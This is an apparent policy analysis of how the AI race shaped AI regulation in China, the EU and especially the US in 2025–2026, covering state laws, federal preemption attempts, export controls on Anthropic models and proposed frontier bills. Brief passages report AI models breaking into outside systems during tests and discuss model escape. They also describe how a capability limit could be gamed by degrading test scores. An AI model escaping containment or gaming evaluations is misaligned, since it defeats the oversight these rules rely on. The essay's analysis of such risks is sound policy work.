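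Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2025 that Chinese leaders loosen control of AI when they feel economically or technologically weak and tighten it when they feel confident. The 2023 concessions and the later labels fit that account, which is close to what the shared-cause view predicts. Their account also implies that DeepSeek's success, which many American officials took as a reason for fewer rules, may have made Chinese officials more comfortable adding them.

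But the new rules don't do much to slow a frontier developer. Labels are easy to add, and the chatbot proposals are aimed at products already in use. China's government dropped a general AI law from its annual legislative plan in 2025 after listing it in the two previous years. A national safety framework that September covered loss of control and AI-assisted weapons, but compliance was voluntary. China therefore tightened its binding rules and extended them from political content toward protecting users, without adding comparable duties for catastrophic risks. One would expect roughly this from a government in a race, but a government that simply cared more about social stability would do the same.

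### Which pressure fits best

No single pressure explains all these cases. Late standards best explain why the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and worry about weak growth best explains the rest of the Omnibus and the turn to investment in Paris. The case for American influence is strongest in Britain, but that influence is hard to separate from Britain's wish to attract American companies. The best European evidence of pressure from the frontier AI race itself comes from 2023, when France and Germany tried to protect their own developers.

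These cases are weak evidence on whether race pressure is a strong shared cause of looser AI rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government has a 70% chance of loosening its rules over two years if race pressure is a strong shared cause, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Britain's delay then multiplies the odds of a shared cause by about 2.3 (0.7 divided by 0.3), and China's tightening cancels that out by dividing them by the same amount. The EU would break the tie, but it counts as loosening on high-risk systems and as tightening on frontier models. China would also count as loosening if one included only rules that slow frontier development. Moreover, the governments watch one another, so their decisions aren't fully independent evidence.

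The EU did not retreat on its rules for frontier models, which matter more for catastrophic risks than its rules for recruitment software. This may have been easier for the EU than it would be for others, because Mistral is its only prominent frontier developer and most of the burden falls on companies based elsewhere. European officials are also using the race as an argument for rules. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, EU officials have warned that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, and the EU is again seeking a global agreement.

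## The attempts to override state AI laws

After Trump revoked the federal reporting duty in January 2025, the main binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk came from the states. Republican leaders in Washington, backed by much of the AI industry, soon tried to override state AI laws, often arguing that the country couldn't win the AI race under 50 sets of rules. By early December 2026, they had failed to pass a federal statute, and the safety laws of California and New York still stood.

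The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state laws, either by replacing them with its own or by forbidding states to regulate a subject at all. It can also set a floor that states may exceed, or a ceiling on how strict their rules can be. A moratorium pauses state laws for a fixed time without necessarily replacing them. The public loses little if Congress replaces a state testing law with an equally good federal one, but if Congress only removes the state law, the public has to rely on companies' promises and on general law, such as liability.

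### Five attempts in 13 months

| Attempt | State laws at risk | Federal safety rules in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Nearly all laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, November–December 2025 | State AI laws in general | None announced | Leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | "Onerous" laws, one at a time | A possible disclosure standard | Most agencies missed their deadlines |
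| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | No new regulator | Congress hasn't enacted it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Sponsors narrowed it in July |

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI, while allowing laws that "facilitate" it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, opposed the moratorium. Its report *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* says the moratorium's definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool. Unlike the House version, Senator Cruz's version didn't exempt criminal laws, so it might have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images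 of child abuse.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions concern federal money. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to a $42.5 billion program that helps states build broadband networks. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then turned against it, saying it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the vote suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. He later promised to bring the idea back.

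That November, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. On December 2, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

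Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order instead. The White House text says that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It also accuses states of forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. The order gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
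- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some of the broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from such states unless they agreed not to enforce the laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when consumer protection law overrides state rules on what models say.

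A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order has an effect only if the government sues and a court agrees. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, supports federal oversight of AI but found that only the Justice Department had met its March deadline. In late June, Commerce still hadn't published its list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC voted on July 1 to seek comments on a draft statement, in which it argued that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override them.

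The administration returned to Congress in March 2026 with a framework that would have shielded developers from lawsuits and overridden state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). This would have weakened liability, another safeguard, along with state regulation.

The Great American AI Act, a June draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered much more in return. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating"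 the development of AI models, but they could still have regulated how people used AI.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good. He expected courts to look at a state law's effect rather than its label. The draft could then override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material, and perhaps chatbot rules that a company could meet only by retraining its model. He worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI may be more dangerous.

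The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office still named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets.

### Colorado's replaced law

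Colorado is the one state where federal pressure may have helped remove an AI law. Its 2024 AI Act, due to take effect in June 2026, gave developers and users of AI duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later without waiting for Commerce's list. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act for the time being. In May, before any court had ruled on whether the act was constitutional, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

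The lawsuit probably made the change more urgent but wasn't its only cause. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that efforts to amend and delay the act were already under way. The AI race also wasn't the government's main complaint. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a senior official objecting to "woke DEI ideology", a reference to diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

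The equal protection argument would be hard to use against California's or New York's safety laws, which don't tell companies how to treat different groups. A claim that the laws violate free speech by forcing companies to publish information seems more plausible, and Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws open to that challenge.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law was stricter than the one it now has. Before training a model, developers covered by SB 1047 would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down fully, according to the Legislature's summary. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after the industry campaigned against it. He objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and he worried about holding back innovation. He also argued that smaller, specialized models could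 be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at large ones might give the public a false sense of security. The federal campaign to override state AI laws hadn't begun yet, so it can't explain the veto.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then expanded SB 53 to require companies to publish safety frameworks. He did so about a week after the US Senate removed the moratorium, which would have blocked the requirement.

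Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main requirements. The most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

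California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet, so the law's main visible effect is on what companies publish. OpenAI cited the law, among others, when it put manipulation back into its written policies. But Bullock points out that xAI complies with a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

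New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December, then replaced the text with something close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers refused her changes. Lawmakers won back some stronger rules on reporting incidents, and she signed the bill on the understanding that they would amend it. The amendments became law in March 2026.

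| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | Replaced | January 2027 |

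As the second row shows, the most important loss was a rule that could have made it illegal to release a dangerous model. Both of the stricter bills had such a rule, while the laws that survived mainly require companies to explain and report what they do. New York also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that a company's revenue, rather than the computing power it uses, now determines whether it has the heaviest duties. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very powerful model and avoid those duties.

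Lobbyists had argued that state laws should match so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The timing suggests that federal pressure may also have influenced Hochul, since Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported her rewrite on the day Trump signed his order. A governor who feared a federal lawsuit might well prefer a text that another large state had already adopted. But so might a governor who was simply listening to companies, and there is no public evidence that the order changed Hochul's mind. Signing any such law a week after the order was also somewhat defiant.

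### Why the attempts stalled

Early attempts at preemption would have taken away much of states' power to regulate AI and given them nothing in return. A senator who voted for the moratorium would have had to explain why nobody could regulate a harmful chatbot for up to ten years. Blackburn wanted federal laws on children's online safety and privacy before any preemption. Trump's order seems to reflect this concern, since it directed his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws.

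Conservatives also had their own reasons to object. Many distrust large technology companies, and many think states should govern themselves. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium in a letter to congressional leaders. The Center for American Progress makes the case for state self-government on constitutional grounds, saying that the moratorium would have stopped states from setting rules for their own elections and courts. That is a fair objection to a ban on nearly all state AI laws, but a weak one to a federal law about frontier models, because companies sell those models nationwide.

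State lawmakers of both parties kept passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, says states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. Illinois lawmakers almost unanimously approved a bill that copied parts of the California and New York laws and added independent audits. The public seems to agree. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

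The industry was also divided. Large technology companies and their trade groups lobbied for the moratorium, but Anthropic opposed it and, Jung notes, later argued for reading preemption narrowly. Yet in October 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Safety advocates called the draft too weak, and Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language. So even a company that supports regulation may prefer a single federal law to state laws, especially if it helped write the federal one.

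These disagreements were decisive because preemption outside a budget bill needs 60 Senate votes, which means support from both parties. Even if a majority of senators believed there was an AI race, they could still fail to override state laws.

### The case for one national standard

Differing state laws cause real problems. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for customers in other states, who never voted for its lawmakers. Some differences are easy to handle. A developer that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can report to both within 72 hours. Compliance is harder if two states define an incident differently, or if one requires a design that another forbids. Large companies can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small firm selling hiring software in 20 states may have to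 learn a different law for each.

These costs are a better argument for preempting rules on chatbots and hiring than for preempting frontier safety laws. Only a few companies build frontier models, and Bullock finds that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. The Center for American Progress says that large technology companies often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a single standard. If so, they wanted lighter rules at least as much as uniform ones.

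A more persuasive argument is that a federal agency would have more expertise. Illinois requires audits, but its law doesn't explicitly let officials write detailed rules for auditors, whom the AI companies choose and pay. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. A federal agency could license auditors and remove bad ones. It would also have more staff and more access to secret information about threats.

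But with a single regulator, nobody else can step in if federal officials fail to enforce a rule. The Great American AI Act would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government would not be what Trahan's office called "a single point of failure". That would help if federal officials were unwilling to act, but not if the law itself was weak, because the states would be enforcing the same law.

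### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many new AI bills. Trahan has already proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption so that the Act sets a minimum standard and more protective state laws survive. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

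Broad preemption without federal safety rules is now very unlikely to pass. A strict federal law may not pass either, because it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes these obstacles will lead to a compromise with light rules. If Congress passes nothing, the state laws will remain in place, and the administration will still be able to challenge them in court.

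### How the race reached the states

State regulation survived a campaign that openly used the AI race as an argument against it, which counts against a strong version of the common-cause claim. If race pressure weakened every part of government in the same way, we would expect Congress to have readily removed the state laws. States may be less exposed to that pressure because they are not responsible for national defense or foreign policy, and their lawmakers answer to people worried about children, jobs and scams. State laws are also harder to remove than a safeguard that depends on a president's signature, because many separate legislatures control them.

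Race pressure may still have affected how strict the laws were. If states compete for AI companies by weakening regulation, the weakest laws should be where the companies are. California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), and its governor vetoed the strict bill and signed a light one. Illinois has much less of the industry to lose, and its law goes further. But Illinois acted later, after Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so fear of the technology could also explain the difference.

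There is less evidence that the threat of preemption weakened state laws. The Associated Press found that lawmakers had retreated from their broadest bills mainly because governors vetoed or blocked them as too hard on the industry, and that Trump's order didn't seem to discourage new bills. SB 53 grew stronger just after the moratorium failed, which could mean the threat had been holding it back, but the experts' report released two weeks before the vote could also explain the change. Only the timing of New York's rewrite suggests that the threat influenced it. The federal government did help remove a law in Colorado, though for reasons that had little to do with China.

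The push for uniform state laws may have done more damage than the threat of preemption. States that copy one another's laws also copy their weaknesses. A vague safety framework that satisfies California's law may also satisfy the similar ones in New York and Illinois, unless New York's regulators or Illinois's auditors demand more. In that case, the three laws give less protection than three independently designed ones would, even though Congress hasn't overridden any of them.

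## Can regulation tighten while the race continues?

State AI laws survived largely because Congress couldn't agree to remove them. The federal government's own actions in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that a race weakens regulation. American companies were still racing each other and China that year, but in June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and got OpenAI to hold back a launch. By December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let officials block dangerous models.

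### Why a race can create demand for rules

A company loses ground if it slows down alone, but not if all its rivals slow down too. That is why both firms in the worked game did best when both had caps, and why the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model may want common rules. A company can therefore sincerely lobby for a limit that it would refuse to adopt by itself.

But the rule has to cover every serious rival, and an American law can't slow a developer in China. So American companies will probably favor common rules most when their closest competitors are also American, and less as Chinese models catch up.

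Incidents may lead governments to want rules. An official who has never seen an AI system do serious damage may put the chance of disaster at 5% and decide that racing is worth it. If a frightening incident raises that estimate to 15%, the official may prefer mutual restraint, even though the rival is as close as before. The rival government can see the same incident and may revise its own estimate.

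Competition might improve company safety work directly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, and the effect can apply only to practices that job candidates know about. He also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real".

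### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The federal intervention began after Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The White House then started work on an executive order.

According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled a draft executive order on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing against Chinese models. The draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, while the order Trump signed on June 2 asked for 30. If the reports are right, this is one of the clearest cases of race pressure weakening a particular rule, although companies that disliked the 90-day wait may also have contributed to the change.

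Participation is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government gets 30 days to examine a model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing.

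Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory export control directive suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all its customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns.

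On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The analysis also warns that the administration's moves could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

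The interventions were short. Anthropic's customers lost access to the two models for a little under three weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for its clearance. Neither company had to stop using its models for its own research. The government controlled who could use a finished model, which is different from slowing the development of the next one.

### Why critics call it licensing

A licensing system needs a standard, an official who decides whether a product meets it, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The executive order supplied only the beginnings of a standard. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded from the order's contents that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate".

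Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The export controls on Anthropic showed other companies what could happen to them, and OpenAI then agreed to a request it disliked and waited for approval. In October, Conner (2026) again called the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had reportedly finished its review framework in early August but not published it, so outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

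Conner works for a liberal think tank that opposes much of what Trump does, but some on the right agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026) was published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Its author had called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, and by June 26 considered that view proven correct.

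The legal basis is weak. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Export controls do rest on a statute, however. Companies with products to launch may also prefer a 12-day wait to a lawsuit, and as long as they do, the arrangement can work as a license.

"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened in June and July, but it is less clear that two companies' experience amounts to a lasting system.

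The arrangement's one real strength as a safeguard is speed, since Commerce did in a day what would have taken Congress months. But a developer can't design a model to meet criteria it hasn't seen, and officials can apply secret criteria unevenly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. Conner points out that the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, and that no public rule would stop a president from approving one company's model and blocking its competitor's. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a partial fix. Officials would keep the tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face review.

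### The calls for a slower pace

Pressure for rules grew over the summer, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They cited the incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws.

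Senators from both parties called loudly for AI legislation, but Congress passed no law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators told Stanciuc, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026), that none of these proposals would advance.

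That month Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI. He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with some. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

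Trump met industry leaders at the White House on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

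Under the accord, the companies are now due to hire external auditors by December 31 and follow with control standards and board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). That is more than the companies had jointly promised before. But the accord is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves, so the protection it adds depends mostly on the companies' willingness to follow through.

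Trump was therefore much less demanding about the pace of development than Commerce had been about access to finished models three months earlier.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, both companies went further. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had also announced a training delay at Anthropic.

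Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

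The delay is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race-to-the-bottom argument. Anthropic's February policy did not promise a delay when the race was close and competitors were careless, but the company delayed in a close race anyway. A company that cared only about its position would probably not have delayed, unless it expected the publicity to outweigh the lost time.

One company's delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't stop the others. Suppose Anthropic's closest competitor is two weeks behind. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the competitor gets there first, and the new capabilities arrive only two weeks later than they would have. Anthropic has then held back for six weeks to gain the public two. A common rule is supposed to solve this collective action problem.

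The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

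Any such limit needs a measure. One candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum value.

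A limit on perplexity would be easy to game. A company near the minimum allowed perplexity could make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without making it worse at anything else. Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much more capable without improving its predictions of text.

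Still, the leaders of two fiercely competing companies called on the same day for limits that would bind them both, as we would expect if the argument for common rules is right. Agreeing on a measure would probably be harder, since each company may favor the one that suits how it builds models.

It is also unclear how much slowing would be enough. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If careful development isn't enough, a modest limit on its pace would only postpone the problem.

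### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, a sharp change from the bills of the previous 18 months.

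| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Government approval of each advanced model | Government safety standards, with power to block |
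| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | One |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal practice into a licensing system backed by law. That would address the complaint that officials have no clear authority. Whether it would also prevent favoritism depends on how much of the process becomes public and whether courts can review it.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the limits Amodei and OpenAI's leaders want. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would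 be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would not begin until the middle of 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

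The FRONTIER Act changed quickly, in ways that may protect the public better but make the bill harder to pass. The July version had a Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and promised uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision dropped the attempt to override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

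### Rules that hurt cheaper rivals

Companies that ask for regulation may want protection from competitors. Suppose new mandatory audits cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual AI sales, and 20% for one with $100 million. The larger company might lobby for the audits even if it thought they wouldn't improve safety.

The objection is weaker against bills that exempt small firms. The original FRONTIER Act put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. But cheaper rivals aren't always small, and some release models that anyone can download. Liability for unintended actions would be especially hard on those developers because they can't take back weights they have published, while OpenAI can shut off a misbehaving model or change its safeguards overnight. Such liability might be justified, since an irreversible release is more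 dangerous, and still benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

One way to separate safety from self-interest is to look at which of a company's proposals would hurt the company itself the most. Risk assessments and audits would add little work for Anthropic because it already does much of what they require. Keeping export controls on chips holds back its Chinese competitors. But a limit on the growth of capabilities would bind the companies at the frontier first and let others catch up, so Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving up part of their lead.

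Even this doesn't quite prove good faith, because the leading companies spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a shared limit might let them all spend less. An agreement among competitors to hold back better products would ordinarily look like a cartel, which is a good reason for public officials to set the limit instead of the companies. The limit could still be worth having, because a rule that makes companies richer can also make the public safer. By Wei and colleagues' standard, it would count as regulatory capture only if it went against the public interest.

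The self-interest objection therefore applies more to the details of a law than to whether to have one. Legislators should be most suspicious of requirements that the leading companies already meet and their challengers don't.

### Security controls and accidents

Accidents can happen without an enemy, but national security officials mostly worry about who might get hold of a powerful model. The June 12 directive, for example, barred foreign nationals but not Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's citizenship, Americans could have kept using the same models that day. That might make sense against spies, but a model that behaves dangerously is no safer when an American uses it. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, presumably including some who worked on safety.

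The order has a similar limitation. It selects models for review by their hacking ability, which the Congressional Research Service sees as part of a continued shift from AI safety toward AI security. A test of hacking ability gives some indication of how much damage an escaped model could do, but much less of whether the model would try to escape. The summer's break-ins also happened while the companies were testing models, and a review tied to release can come too late to prevent such incidents.

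The same government also wants to use the technology quickly. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable systems, but an agency that depends on a model has some reason to approve the next one without close scrutiny.

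A government review could fail to reduce the total risk from a new model if it makes the company less careful. Suppose half the risk comes from attackers who use the model after release and half from accidents inside the company. A review that stops 60% of the attacks and none of the accidents cuts the total risk by 30%. But if the company treats the review as a substitute for its own caution, and the risk of accidents rises by 60%, the total returns to its original level. Rasmussen described the same habit in industry, where people keep relying on a defense that isn't protecting them.

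Security reviews offer some protection against accidents. Better protection for a model's weights makes theft harder, and officials who examine a model for hacking risks may notice other problems. The power to halt a release could be used in any emergency. But embedded evaluators and testing before internal use address accidents far more directly, and so far these measures are voluntary or exist only in a draft bill.

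### Which explanation fits 2026

An easing of the race probably does not explain why regulation tightened, because almost all the evidence suggests the race continued. Trump pulled a draft order in May out of concern about Chinese models, Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July, and in November Amodei still counted the gaps between companies in months. The one sign of easing came in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

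Alarm better explains the timing. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos set off the order, and the summer's break-ins set off the letters and many of the bills. The race was partly responsible for that alarm, since competition helps produce models with frightening abilities sooner. The race can therefore weaken a safeguard and also create demand for a new one. This makes simultaneous failure less likely than the common-cause claim implies, provided the warning comes before a disaster and governments act on it in time.

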